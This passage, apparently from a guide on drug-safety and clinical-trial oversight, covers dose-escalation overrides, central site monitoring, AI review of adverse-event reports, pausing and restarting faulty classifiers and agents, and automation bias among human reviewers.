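probability that p exceeds 0.30 = 1 − 0.30⁴ = 99.2%

With a cutoff of 95%, the rule bars this dose and every higher one for the rest of the trial. After two toxicities in three patients, the density is 12p²(1 − p), and

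probability that p exceeds 0.30 = 1 − (4 × 0.30³ − 3 × 0.30⁴) = 91.6%

The team reduces the dose, but can return to the higher dose if patients do well on the lower one. If the rule bars the lowest dose, the trial stops.

Protocols commonly let a committee choose a lower dose than the rule recommends, but not a higher one. The committee can correct an overly cautious dose the next month, but a dose that is too high may irreversibly harm the next patients, and the ethics committee and regulator will not have agreed to it. A sponsor that wants to exceed the rule's recommended dose should therefore amend the protocol and obtain approval first.

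Caution also has drawbacks. Treating three extra patients at each of five doses would add 15 people to a trial that might have needed only 30, and many of those 15 would receive doses too low to help. A committee that keeps refusing increases may also settle on a weak dose, and a useful drug could then fail in the next trial. Each time the committee refuses, it should state what would allow the increase. For example, the minutes might read: "One of six patients had a toxicity. The recommended dose under the rule is 40 mg, but we will stay at 20 mg because two patients have unexplained rises in liver enzymes. We will treat three more patients and raise the dose if none of them has a similar rise within four weeks."

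The easiest upward override to miss happens before anyone applies the rule. With two toxicities in six patients, the dose stays the same. If a physician then decides that the cancer caused one of them, the count falls to one in six and the recommendation changes to an increase. She may be right, but nobody will have recorded an override. Cause should be decided before the calculation, preferably by a clinician who doesn't know how many toxicities the other patients have had. The record should include the dose recommendation under both counts.

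### Comparing one site with the rest

Central statistical monitoring compares each site's data with data from all the other sites, one measurement at a time. The software may test the averages, the spread of the values, missing entries, the days of visits and the last digits of blood pressure readings. Someone inventing data can easily get the average right but make the spread too small. Many systems combine the p-values from these tests into a single score and flag the sites with the highest scores.

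Suppose a site has reported 48 adverse events in 40 patients, while other sites average two events per patient, so 80 would be expected. If sites differed only by chance, the shortfall would be 3.6 standard deviations, which would almost certainly raise a flag. But hospitals differ in their patients and in how thoroughly they ask about symptoms. If those differences typically amount to 0.4 events per patient, the shortfall is only 1.75 standard deviations, and most systems would not flag the site. A monitor reviewing a flag should therefore check whether the test allowed for ordinary differences between sites.

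She should also expect false alarms. Fifty tests at each of 100 sites make 5,000 comparisons, and about 50 will have a p-value below 0.01 even if every site is doing its job.

Suppose the simpler test flagged the site above. The monitor finds that the site's patients have been in the trial for three months on average, compared with five months elsewhere. Three-fifths of the expected 80 events is 48, the number the site reported, so she can close the flag. She should then change the check to count events per patient-month, or it will keep flagging every newly opened site.

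If the follow-up times had been the same, she would have compared the trial's electronic forms with the hospital's records. Six unreported events in ten patients' records would be reason to escalate, first by having the site search the other 30 patients' records for serious events and then by sending an auditor. A typical mistake is to close the flag because the investigator says her patients are unusually healthy, even though her own reporting is in question. A broader mistake is to raise the threshold for every site after one false alarm.

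### How often flagged sites had real problems

Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested a simpler form of central monitoring in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. Their academic unit, which ran cancer trials, used preset warning signs, such as poor data return, to choose which sites to visit. For each of 42 flagged sites, the researchers also visited a similar site that had not been flagged. They found at least one new major or critical problem at 37 of the flagged sites and 34 of the others. When they excluded problems with renewing patients' consent, the counts were 36 and 25.

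Although 88% of those flags were real, that figure could mislead because a visit to almost any site would have found a problem. The second comparison is more encouraging, but the researchers made it after seeing which problems were common. The flags probably did point to worse sites while missing many problems at other sites, so monitors should still visit a few unflagged ones.

In *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (2024), de Viron, Trotta and colleagues examined 1,111 flagged sites in 159 trials that had used software sold by CluePoints, where de Viron and Trotta worked. After the trial teams followed up, 83% of the sites improved on their statistical measures. In two older trials that had not used the software, 56% of comparable sites improved anyway.

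The 56% matters more than the 83% because a site with an extreme result in March will usually look more ordinary by June even if nobody intervenes. Part of the extreme was chance. The software's contribution is therefore closer to the difference of 27 percentage points, and even that depends on two old trials being a fair comparison. The measure was also how closely a site's data resembled other sites' data, so a site could improve without reporting any of the reactions it had missed.

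### AI review of serious adverse events

Sponsors have seven days to report a suspected reaction in a trial that is unexpected and fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious unexpected reactions. Classification errors therefore need correcting sooner than in most marketed-drug work. If software assigns the 15-day deadline to a fatal case that arrives on a Tuesday, a reviewer who checks its output every Monday will find the mistake on day six, with one day left to submit the report.

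Thunk.AI, which sells software for automating pharmacovigilance case intake, tested three language models on 75 invented cases, including clinical trial cases, blinded trials and cases written to steer the outcome. According to *Thunk.AI Publishes Open Benchmark for AI Automation in Pharmacovigilance Case Intake*, 37 of the cases required an expedited report. When the models carried out the whole procedure in one step, they missed between three and nine of the 37. On the company's platform, which splits the procedure into a structured workflow, none of the models missed any.

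The benchmark is public, so other companies can repeat it on the models they plan to buy. But Thunk.AI designed both the test and the product, and finding no misses among 37 reports is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 8%. The gap between the two arrangements is probably the more useful result. A sponsor that approves a model should test it in the workflow its staff will use, and retest it if they change the workflow.

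Other teams are working on which cases a person should see. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bristol Myers Squibb system that works out where one course of cancer treatment ended and the next began. The system bases its confidence on clinicians' past decisions instead of the model's own certainty, which can be high even when the model is wrong, as it was for the translation model in the earlier guardrail study. It sends the least-supported cases to clinicians and returns their answers to the model as precedents. The researchers ran simulations on 136 patients with multiple myeloma. One clinician's mistake could become a precedent for many later cases, so someone has to be able to withdraw a precedent and recheck the cases that relied on it.

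Software can also look for events that no investigator reported. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) describes language-model agents that search clinical notes for skin reactions to immunotherapy, with people reviewing the findings. In a trial, such a finding should go to the investigator as a question. She may know that a new detergent caused the rash, but if she dismisses the finding, she should record why.

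Formal discussion of AI for reviewing trial events still seems limited in Europe. EMA's list of AI uses that companies raised with regulators in 2025 includes case report management, but only for marketed drugs. For trials, the list includes predicting outcomes, assessing endpoints and finding biological markers of safety problems.

### Sending trial signals to the FDA in real time

On 28 April 2026, the FDA announced two trials that would send it safety and efficacy signals as they emerged. They are AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE, a phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC, an early trial in small cell lung cancer that was still in site selection. The agency agreed with each sponsor on criteria for reporting signals, and had already received and validated signals from TRAVERSE through the technology company Paradigm Health.

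According to Becaris Publishing, an algorithm checks the trial data against the agreed criteria and sends only relevant signals and endpoints to the sponsor and the FDA. Faster reporting therefore applies only to what the criteria cover. Suppose they call for an alert after two cases of life-threatening liver injury within 30 days. One such case and five slightly milder ones would not trigger an alert, though many physicians would want to know about them. The investigator, sponsor and monitoring committee need a way to raise concerns without going through the algorithm, and someone should regularly review a sample of the data it didn't forward.

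Faster reporting also brings in data that nobody has checked. In *3 Views From Inside FDA's RTCT Pilot*, Schell quotes Emma Meagher of the University of Pennsylvania as saying that a site can transmit data as soon as staff enter them in the source record. Amgen's chief medical officer, Paul Burton, told him that patient safety and data integrity remain central. Neither statement explains who will verify an alarming laboratory result before the FDA reacts to it. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, reports that BIO, the US biotechnology industry group, asked the agency whether it would receive raw health records, uncleaned trial data or sponsor-verified data.

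In *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, the lawyers Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026) say it isn't clear how the FDA can discuss a danger it sees with a sponsor who is still blinded, or what happens if the monitoring committee has looked at the same data and decided to continue. They also warn that rolling analysis, like repeated looks by a committee, can produce false findings. With 50 looks at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false finding is about 32%.

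Statisticians can control that error with methods that remain valid however often someone looks at the data, though these methods require stronger evidence at each look. A US research programme called SURPASS is seeking proposals for such "always-valid" analysis, along with software agents for running trials, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026). Because these methods don't determine who may act on a result, the sponsor, committee and FDA should agree in writing before a real-time trial starts on who verifies a signal, who may see it by treatment arm, and whose decision stands in the first 24 hours.

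The FDA also proposed a wider pilot of AI in early trials, covering dose escalation and safety monitoring among other uses. In *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the agency asked how to measure the speed of detecting and responding to safety signals, and the agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions. Agreement is a poor measure of success on its own, because a committee that approved every recommendation would show 100% agreement. Researchers would learn more if the committee recorded its own choice before seeing the software's, and they then followed the patients in the cases where the two differed.

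Almost 240 organisations and individuals responded. As Al-Faruque reports, the drug industry group PhRMA wanted people to review the output of the FDA's own AI before it influenced a regulatory decision. BIO asked how the agency would distinguish decision support from autonomous decisions, and whether an AI recommendation on dosing would require a protocol amendment. The answer is fairly simple for BOIN because the protocol can list every possible recommendation in a small table, but a model that learns during the trial could recommend something that no ethics committee has considered.

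The agency planned to choose the pilot's participants in August 2026. The two real-time trials have so far shown that signals can reach the FDA quickly, but not that anyone makes better decisions as a result.

### EMA's screening tools for trial reactions

EMA is working on a different problem. A sponsor can see its own trials, but regulators receive reports of suspected unexpected serious reactions (SUSARs) from every sponsor. If three companies are testing similar drugs and each has one case of the same rare heart inflammation, only a regulator may be able to connect the cases.

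The HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group plans screening tools for the second quarter of 2027, which will let the EU's medicines agencies search these reports. It also plans guidance on AI in clinical development and in pharmacovigilance.

Reviewers will need to interpret flags from the trial reports with particular care. EudraVigilance received about 3.5 trial reports for every case in 2025, so a tool that counted reports instead of cases could flag follow-ups as a cluster of new cases. The trials in the database also cover very different patients. Infections will look unusually common with a leukaemia drug if most of the comparison reports come from healthy volunteers or people with migraine. An assessor who dismisses a flag for that reason should repeat the comparison within leukaemia trials. If the excess remains, she can ask the sponsors how many people received each treatment, which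 she can't determine from the reports alone.

### How an override can reveal who is taking the drug

Blinding keeps people's expectations from affecting treatment or the reporting of symptoms. An override can break it even if no one mentions a treatment arm. Suppose an unblinded statistician notices raised liver enzymes among patients on the drug and asks a site to test patients 14, 22 and 31 every week. If all three are on the drug, the site's staff can easily guess that from her request. Testing every patient in the trial weekly costs more, but it protects the patients without revealing who is on the drug.

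Dosing software creates the same risk. A doctor instructed to reduce a patient's dose because of a drug level in the blood knows that the patient isn't taking placebo. In some trials, an independent person prevents this by sending matching sham adjustments for patients in the comparison group.

An alert can strongly suggest which treatment a patient is receiving even if it doesn't include the treatment code. If 40% of patients on a drug and 5% on placebo develop low white cell counts, a patient with a low count in a trial with equal groups has an 89% chance of being on the drug. A blinded monitor who investigates ten such alerts will have a good idea of who is taking it. When a laboratory result is this revealing, an unblinded physician outside the trial team should handle the alerts.

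Reporting to regulators needs similar separation. Sponsors usually unblind a suspected unexpected reaction before reporting it, and a reaction in a patient on placebo generally doesn't qualify for an expedited report. A shared log that shows which cases went to regulators could therefore reveal the treatment, even if the treatment column is hidden. The blinded team should see the medical event but not the reporting decision. In an emergency, an investigator who needs to know what a patient has taken must still be able to find out at once.

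ICH adopted E6(R3), the current version of its guideline on good clinical practice, in January 2025. It has applied in the EU since July 2025, and the FDA published it as guidance that September. Under the guideline, sponsors should match their monitoring to the trial's risks, and they can use central monitoring to complement or replace some site visits. The guideline covers computerised systems in general and doesn't require a person to read every automated output. Sponsors have to validate those systems in proportion to their importance, control who has access, and keep a record of changes to the data.

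Under E6(R3), a sponsor shouldn't change data an investigator entered unless the change is justified, the investigator has agreed in advance, and someone documents it. A central monitor who is sure that a potassium reading of 45 should be 4.5 therefore has to ask the site instead of correcting the number herself. The same applies to software that proposes corrections.

The guideline also tells sponsors to plan for the risk of unblinding, define who may see unblinded information, and document any unblinding, whether planned or accidental. They must then assess its effect on the trial. In the liver example, the sponsor would record which site staff saw the request about the three patients, the date, and whether those staff later assessed any of the trial's outcomes. If they did, a colleague who hadn't seen the request could take over the remaining assessments, and the statisticians could repeat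 the final analysis without that site to see whether the result changed.

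## Pausing the monitoring system and working without it

Dismissing a flag or refusing a dose increase overrides one output. When the software itself goes wrong, the person authorised to pause it under the written procedure must decide how much of it to switch off. The department then saves the logs, switches to a fallback, re-examines past outputs, and repairs and tests the software before restarting it.

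A hypothetical company receives 1,500 case reports every weekday. Its software processes 1,200 of them without human help and sends the other 300 to the safety team, which could process 500 a day with overtime.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Missing alerts are easier to overlook than excessive ones, which people soon complain about. Some of the clearest evidence comes from hospital software that reminds doctors about tests and prescriptions. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) describes four faults in such software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*, researchers found the first by chance during a demonstration and the other three only when they reviewed the activity of all 201 alerts. An alert to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug,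 stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system. Another, about testing children for lead, stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule.

The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers. Miliard reported in *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says* that 93% had seen at least one such fault and two-thirds saw them every year. The survey was preliminary, and people who had seen a fault may have been more likely to respond. But the amiodarone fault could easily occur in drug safety, because a screening rule that searches for an old drug code will find no new reports.

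CIOMS recommends monitoring deployed systems for falling performance and for changes in the incoming data. To apply this, a department needs to set limits before anything goes wrong. Suppose a company checks 300 reports a week that its classifier has cleared, and usually finds that 0.5% were cleared wrongly, or one or two per sample. If it pauses the classifier whenever it finds five or more errors, chance alone will cause a pause about once a year. If the error rate rises to 3%, each weekly sample has about a 95% chance of triggering a pause.

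An unexplained drop in flags is another reason to pause the system. The share of reports flagged is a more reliable measure than the count, because the number of reports varies from day to day. If the software normally classes 20% of 1,500 daily reports as serious, chance alone will rarely push that share below 17%. Before pausing the system, someone should check whether the mix of reports has changed, since a patient support programme that sends 500 mild complaints in one day would also lower the share.

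This trigger doesn't work for a rule that rarely raises a flag. A rule that averages two flags a month will produce none in about one month in seven, even when it is working. A better check is to send the system a weekly artificial report that should raise a flag, and to investigate if it doesn't. Each test report needs a label so that it can be kept out of the real data.

A changed data source or a model update should trigger a check even if the figures look normal. Examples include a new reporting form, a new release of the MedDRA dictionary, and a decision to use the software for vaccines as well as medicines. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* also lists changes in clinical recommendations, workflows and institutional policy. None of these changes proves a fault, so the department can leave the software running and have people check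 the affected outputs until the tests are complete.

### How much to switch off

One Monday, the company's reviewers find six serious cases in the previous week's sample of 300 cleared reports. All six came in on the same electronic form. The vendor updated the classifier on Tuesday of the week before last, and the new version seems to ignore that form's hospital admission box.

| Choice | When it fits | What can go wrong |
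|---|---|---|
| Send every output to a person | The output is still useful as a draft | Reviewers accept the same errors |
| Suspend one function | The fault is confined to that function | Another function depends on it |
| Restore the earlier version | The fault began with an update | The old version can't read new forms or codes |
| Stop everything | Nobody knows how far the fault extends, or wrong data are leaving the company | Reports pile up |

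When a classifier misses serious cases, the CIOMS remedy is to review every report it marks as non-serious. This remedy belongs in the first row. At the invented company, it means reading up to 1,200 reports a day. If reading a report takes a tenth of the time needed to process it fully, this adds as much work as processing 120 reports. The team can process 200 more than usual, so no backlog forms. A full stop would add 1,000 reports to the queue every day.

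The cheaper option works only if the reviewers catch what the classifier missed. CIOMS notes that people overlook very rare errors more often than common ones, and a reviewer who sees "non-serious" at the top of each report may be inclined to agree. The company should hide that label during the review.

Restoring the earlier version would be even quicker, if it can handle the current data. Staff should first test it on a few dozen recent reports, including some on the faulty form. Restoring it may also bring back a fault that the update fixed.

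When the extent of a fault is unclear, it makes sense to stop everything briefly and narrow the pause later. In an eight-hour day, each hour of a full stop adds about 125 reports to the company's backlog, which the team could clear in less than a day of overtime. Leaving the software running for that hour could put wrong information into records that other people are already using.

### Saving the logs and checking past outputs

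Before anyone changes a setting, staff should copy the logs, the queue of waiting reports, the incoming documents and the software's outputs. They should also record the model version, thresholds and any written instructions to a language model, and turn off automatic deletion. Rerunning a report later is a poor substitute for saving the original output, because a generative model can give a different answer to the same input.

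The company next has to find the reports that the fault has already affected. It has cleared 10,800 reports in the nine working days since the update, and reading them all would take 900 hours at five minutes each. The logs show that 700 of them arrived on the faulty form, and reading those would take about 58 hours. The company should also read a random 300 of the other 10,100, in case the form is only part of the problem.

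The reviewers should read the oldest of the 700 reports first. Those that arrived on the day of the update are now 13 days old, so if any are serious, the company has two days left to submit them within the EU's 15-day limit. Reading the newest first could delay a misclassified serious report past that deadline.

The fault may also have affected decisions about flags. A physician who dismissed a flag because the software showed no hospital admissions needs to review it again with the corrected reports. Staff can find every dismissal that relied on the faulty version by searching the override records for its version number.

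### Reporting deadlines keep running

The EU's 15-day and 90-day limits for case reports still apply while the software is paused. EMA gives companies monthly figures on how much they submitted within 15 days, counting from day zero. In the US, companies still had 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected, according to the July 2026 text of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The period starts when the company first receives the information, so the time a report spends unopened in a queue counts toward the limit.

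Clinical trials leave less time to absorb a pause. If a report of a fatal unexpected reaction with a seven-day deadline arrives on the first morning of a three-day pause, only four days remain when the software restarts. A pause can also disrupt periodic safety reports on marketed drugs, which US companies submit quarterly for three years after approval and annually after that, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Asks for Input on Post-Market Drug Safety Reporting*.

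The UK regulator's *Business Continuity Plan for MHRA Gateway and ICSR Submissions* gives companies two business days after an MHRA system outage ends to send the reports they couldn't submit, without harming their compliance record. The plan makes no such allowance when a company's own software fails. MHRA expects the company to have backup systems and keep meeting its deadlines. If only the company's electronic connection is broken, it can use another secure transfer method or, as a last resort, deliver the files on a USB stick, but it can't send paper forms by post or fax.

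EMA's good-practice guideline for safety systems covers critical processes and business continuity, and CIOMS wants companies to include AI components in their continuity plans. A usable plan specifies how many reports people can process without the software, in what order they will process them, and how long a pause can last before the company must bring in extra staff.

There seems to be little public evidence about real outages in drug-safety systems, and it concerns planned work more than sudden failure. EMA's *Technical Note on the planned EudraVigilance downtime* (2017) gave six weeks' notice that parts of the database would be unavailable from 8 to 21 November during the move to a new version. Companies and national agencies couldn't use the web application for case reports. Patients and health professionals could still report to companies and national agencies, and signal reviewers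 could still search the existing data, but EMA did not update those data daily.

EMA expected only a small effect on signal work, which is plausible for drugs that have been on sale for years. However, the system could not have flagged a new cluster of reports arriving on 9 November, because its data stopped on the 8th. EMA therefore reminded companies and sponsors of the separate channel for emerging safety issues. The episode is a good model for planned maintenance, but it shows little about how well a department would cope with an unexpected software failure.

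### A three-day stop in numbers

Suppose the company discovers that the update has also corrupted dates and doses, and it stops all the software from Monday to Wednesday. Over those three days it receives 4,500 reports and the team processes 1,500, leaving a backlog of 3,000. From Thursday, the software again handles its usual share of new reports, and the team processes the other 300 a day. The team can process 500 reports a day, so it has time for 200 from the backlog and takes 15 working days to clear it by hand.

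Fifteen working days span three weeks, but the 15-day reporting limit includes weekends. If the team processes the oldest reports first, it will finish those from Monday and Tuesday in time. About 800 of Wednesday's reports will pass day 15 before anyone processes them. If a fifth of all reports are serious, about 160 serious cases will be late.

Alternatively, people can read every report on the day it arrives and process the serious ones first. Reading 1,500 reports takes as much time as processing 150, so the team fully processes only 350 a day during the stop. The last row of the table assumes that readers recognise nine in ten serious cases.

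| | Oldest first | Serious first |
|---|---|---|
| Reports processed per day during the stop | 500 | 350 |
| Backlog on Wednesday evening | 3,000 | 3,450 |
| Working days to clear it by hand | 15 | just over 17 |
| Serious cases late | about 160 | about 35 |

Triage makes the backlog larger and slower to clear, but it prevents most of the late serious reports. Non-serious reports are due within 90 days, so they can wait. The readers mistook most of the 35 late cases for non-serious ones on Wednesday. A text search of the backlog for words such as "admitted", "intensive care" and "died" would probably find some of them within minutes.

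A manager who looks only at the size of the backlog would choose the wrong column. She may also be too optimistic about overtime, because the 15-day figure assumes that the team processes 500 reports a day for 18 working days in a row, when its normal load is 300. If the team manages only 400 a day after the restart, clearing the 3,000 reports takes 30 working days.

Drug companies made similar plans when they expected staff shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Crisis planning for pharmacovigilance compliance management due to COVID-19 pandemic*, from the European drug industry's trade association, EFPIA, put trial cases involving COVID-19 products first, followed by serious cases from other trials, serious spontaneous reports, serious solicited reports and non-serious cases. If staffing became critical, companies could enter less information on non-serious cases, reduce follow-up and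 check only serious cases for duplicates.

Each of these shortcuts leaves work for later. The company should mark any non-serious reports it did not check for duplicates, and check them before relying on any new flag based on them.

EU regulators also published a temporary order of priority for reporting, beginning with serious reports on products for treating or preventing COVID-19. According to *Impact of COVID-19 on EudraVigilance Reporting and Labeling*, it was for companies that, for justified reasons related to the pandemic, couldn't continue normal reporting. A company with a broken classifier can also prioritize its reports, but it shouldn't expect regulators to be as tolerant of late ones.

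### Repair, testing and restart

A fault in an AI system can take longer to fix than one in ordinary software, which a programmer can often correct the same day. CIOMS warns that an immediate fix may not be possible, so extra human review may have to continue for some time. One remedy it suggests is retraining the model on recent or difficult examples. The company must keep the faulty version's uncorrected outputs out of the training data, or the new model will learn the same mistakes.

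When repair fails or costs too much, the CIOMS remedy is to decommission the system. That choice is easier if the company sets a limit in advance. For example, it might agree to replace the classifier if two repairs fail or if full human review lasts longer than eight weeks.

In medical device regulation, CIOMS explains, a developer can write a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended modifications, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. CIOMS thinks the same principles might work in drug safety. The vendor and the company could then agree in advance on the tests for a retrained classifier, instead of negotiating while reports pile up.

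Before restarting the software, staff should test it on reports with known correct answers, as CIOMS suggests doing after every change. The test set should include the cases the faulty version missed and many it classified correctly, because retraining can fix one type of error and introduce another. If the software uses a generative model, staff should test each report several times, because the model's answers can vary between runs. A model that gets a report right 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row.

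A company that used triage during the stop can also test the repaired classifier on all 4,500 reports, since its staff have already judged their seriousness without the software. It can then have a second person read each report on which the classifier and the staff disagree. Some disagreements will be classifier errors, and others will be serious cases that tired readers missed. If the company does this on Thursday, it can still submit those cases on time.

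The system needs closer checks than usual in the first weeks after a restart. For two weeks, people at the invented company might read every cleared report that arrived on the faulty form, along with a larger random sample of the rest. Whoever decides to restart the system should record what would trigger another pause and who approved the test results, preferably someone other than the developer who made the repair.

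Once the software passes its tests, it can help clear the backlog. It normally leaves a fifth of reports to people, so if the team had processed the oldest reports first, people would need to process only 600 of the 3,000, which would take three days instead of 15. The team will therefore be most tempted to skip the tests when the backlog is largest.

### What has to be ready beforehand

The company can restore an earlier version only if it has kept one that still runs. That means keeping the model, its settings, the dictionaries it used and any outside components it depended on. CIOMS advises managing versions of an AI system separately from versions of the surrounding software. Otherwise, undoing a model update might also undo a recent correction to the reporting form.

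The software's actions should be reversible wherever possible. When it finds duplicate reports, it can link them and hide one from the statistics, so that staff can separate them later. If it deleted duplicates instead, a faulty update could destroy thousands of reports overnight. Nobody can recall a letter to a doctor or a submission to a regulator, so the software should hold such messages in an outbox that staff can freeze.

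The contract may give the company the right to stop the software, but its staff also need a way to do so when the vendor's control screen is down. The simplest way is to route reports through a queue on the company's own systems. Closing the queue stops new reports from reaching the vendor, and blocking the return connection stops the vendor's outputs from entering the database. The company must still store incoming reports safely and record when each one arrived.

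Agents that work together should be stopped together. Suppose one reads the documents, a second codes them, a third writes follow-up letters and a fourth submits cases. If staff stop only the second, the third may write letters based on missing or outdated codes. CIOMS warns of such cascading failures and recommends contingency protocols for them. One control should halt all four agents and withdraw their access to other systems. Each agent also needs a record of its last completed step, or it may send the same letters again after the restart. Staff should test stopping and restarting the agents in the middle of a task, because testing them while idle shows very little.

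None of these controls can replace people who still know how to do the work. Gaube and colleagues describe one form of effective oversight as handover, in which people take over when an AI system fails or reaches its limits. To take over safely, people need to know enough about the situation. In a safety department, staff need at least a current list of open cases, their deadlines and the last step completed on each.

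CIOMS expects automation to reduce the size and experience of the drug-safety workforce, much as moving work offshore has done. A smaller or less experienced team can take much longer to clear a backlog. If the invented team could process only 350 reports a day instead of 500, the three-day stop would leave 3,450 reports even without triage. After the restart, the team could process 50 extra reports a day and would need 69 working days to clear the backlog. At 300 a day, it would have no spare capacity and could never clear the backlog by hand.

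A company can test how many reports its staff can process without the software by switching it off for one group of products for a morning every quarter, with extra staff on call. Staff should work from the original documents, and the company should count how many reports they finish and how many they get wrong. If the company has planned for 500 a day and the exercise suggests 350, it can train more people or arrange outside help before it needs them.

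## Reviewer error and how to measure it

Even a well-trained reviewer with the authority to act can make two kinds of mistake. She can accept a wrong output, such as a hospital admission classified as non-serious, or reject a right one, such as a genuine flag that she dismisses as the result of publicity. Efforts to reduce one mistake often increase the other. If a department urges its staff to challenge the software, they will probably catch more of its errors, but they will also overrule it more often when it is right.

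### Why reviewers make these mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the software raised no alert, and commission errors, where they follow a wrong alert. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, note that some people make commission errors even after looking at all the information they need, an effect called "looking but not seeing". A log showing that a reviewer opened a hospital letter therefore doesn't prove that she took it into account.

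Alert fatigue can lead reviewers to overlook real problems. If 95 of every 100 flags are false alarms, a reviewer could dismiss all of them unread and be right 95% of the time. She learns to expect false alarms, and may spend only a few seconds on each flag, including the five real ones.

Reviewers may become less reliable as the software improves, because people tend to overlook rare errors, a tendency CIOMS calls the low-prevalence effect. Suppose the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch half, leaving 25. An update cuts the errors to 10, but reviewers now see so few that they catch only three, leaving seven. The update still helps, but a manager who assumes that reviewers still catch half will think only five errors remain.

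Reviewers who see an automated system make a mistake can come to distrust it and reject its correct outputs. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, asked 50 US pharmacists to compare photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images, with help from an AI model. After each bottle, the pharmacists rated their trust in the model from 0 to 100. Trust fell by about 16 points after an AI error and rose by only about 3 after a correct output, so it would take roughly five correct outputs to restore the trust lost after one error. These changes became smaller as the pharmacists gained experience with the system. The study measured stated trust, so it doesn't show whether the pharmacists overrode correct outputs more often.

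A physician who seldom assesses cases from the original documents may lose the skill to judge a summary. She may then fail to recognise a bad one, or reject a good one because she didn't expect its conclusion. CIOMS warns reviewers about confirmation bias because a surprising output is sometimes correct.

### Experiments with faulty advice

Lyell and colleagues asked 120 medical students in Australia to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the system correctly warned about it. In others it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead, and in the rest it gave no warnings.

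| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the dangerous drug | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Students left out a safe drug | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a significant difference. About half of the students (49%) would have missed the dangerous drug without any alerts, so automation bias accounts for the other 29 percentage points of the 78%.

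Experience helps reviewers resist wrong automated suggestions, but it may not help enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

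Pharmacists did much better in a trial that used a real AI model. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes how 30 pharmacists each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI help. Half the pharmacists saw only the AI's verdict on features such as colour and imprint, and the other half also saw a chart of its confidence. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

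| Situation | Alone | AI verdict only | AI verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI objects | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI approves | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI approves | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI objects | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The pharmacists could see the pills for themselves, which may explain why wrong advice misled them less than it misled the medical students. With either kind of help, they made slightly more correct decisions overall than they did alone. But each pharmacist saw only two bottles in which the AI approved the wrong drug, so each group made only 30 of these decisions. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% is 25 correct decisions versus 23, which is far too small to show that the confidence chart protects patients. The evidence about false objections is stronger because each pharmacist saw 16 of them.

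Language models give their advice in fluent prose, which may make it more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for physicians with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the recommendations were faulty, the drop on those cases may have been closer to 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so the drop may have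 been even larger among those who did.

Physicians can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed invented patients with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians who had the model may have gained so little from it because they distrusted it or because they were unfamiliar with it.

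The most encouraging result comes from the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of the model's responses, but assessments by cardiologists working with the model still contained fewer errors overall. The researchers concluded that cardiologists usually noticed the hallucinations. Many of these were mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The 6.5% excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists overlooked, because it is based on their own reports.

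### How far this applies to drug-safety reviewers

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they randomly gave drug-safety reviewers right and wrong outputs and counted how many errors the reviewers caught. CIOMS says that experience with studies of people and AI working together in pharmacovigilance is limited. In the Bayer and GSK trials of signal triage, reviewers saw the model's prediction before they decided, but neither trial deliberately included wrong predictions.

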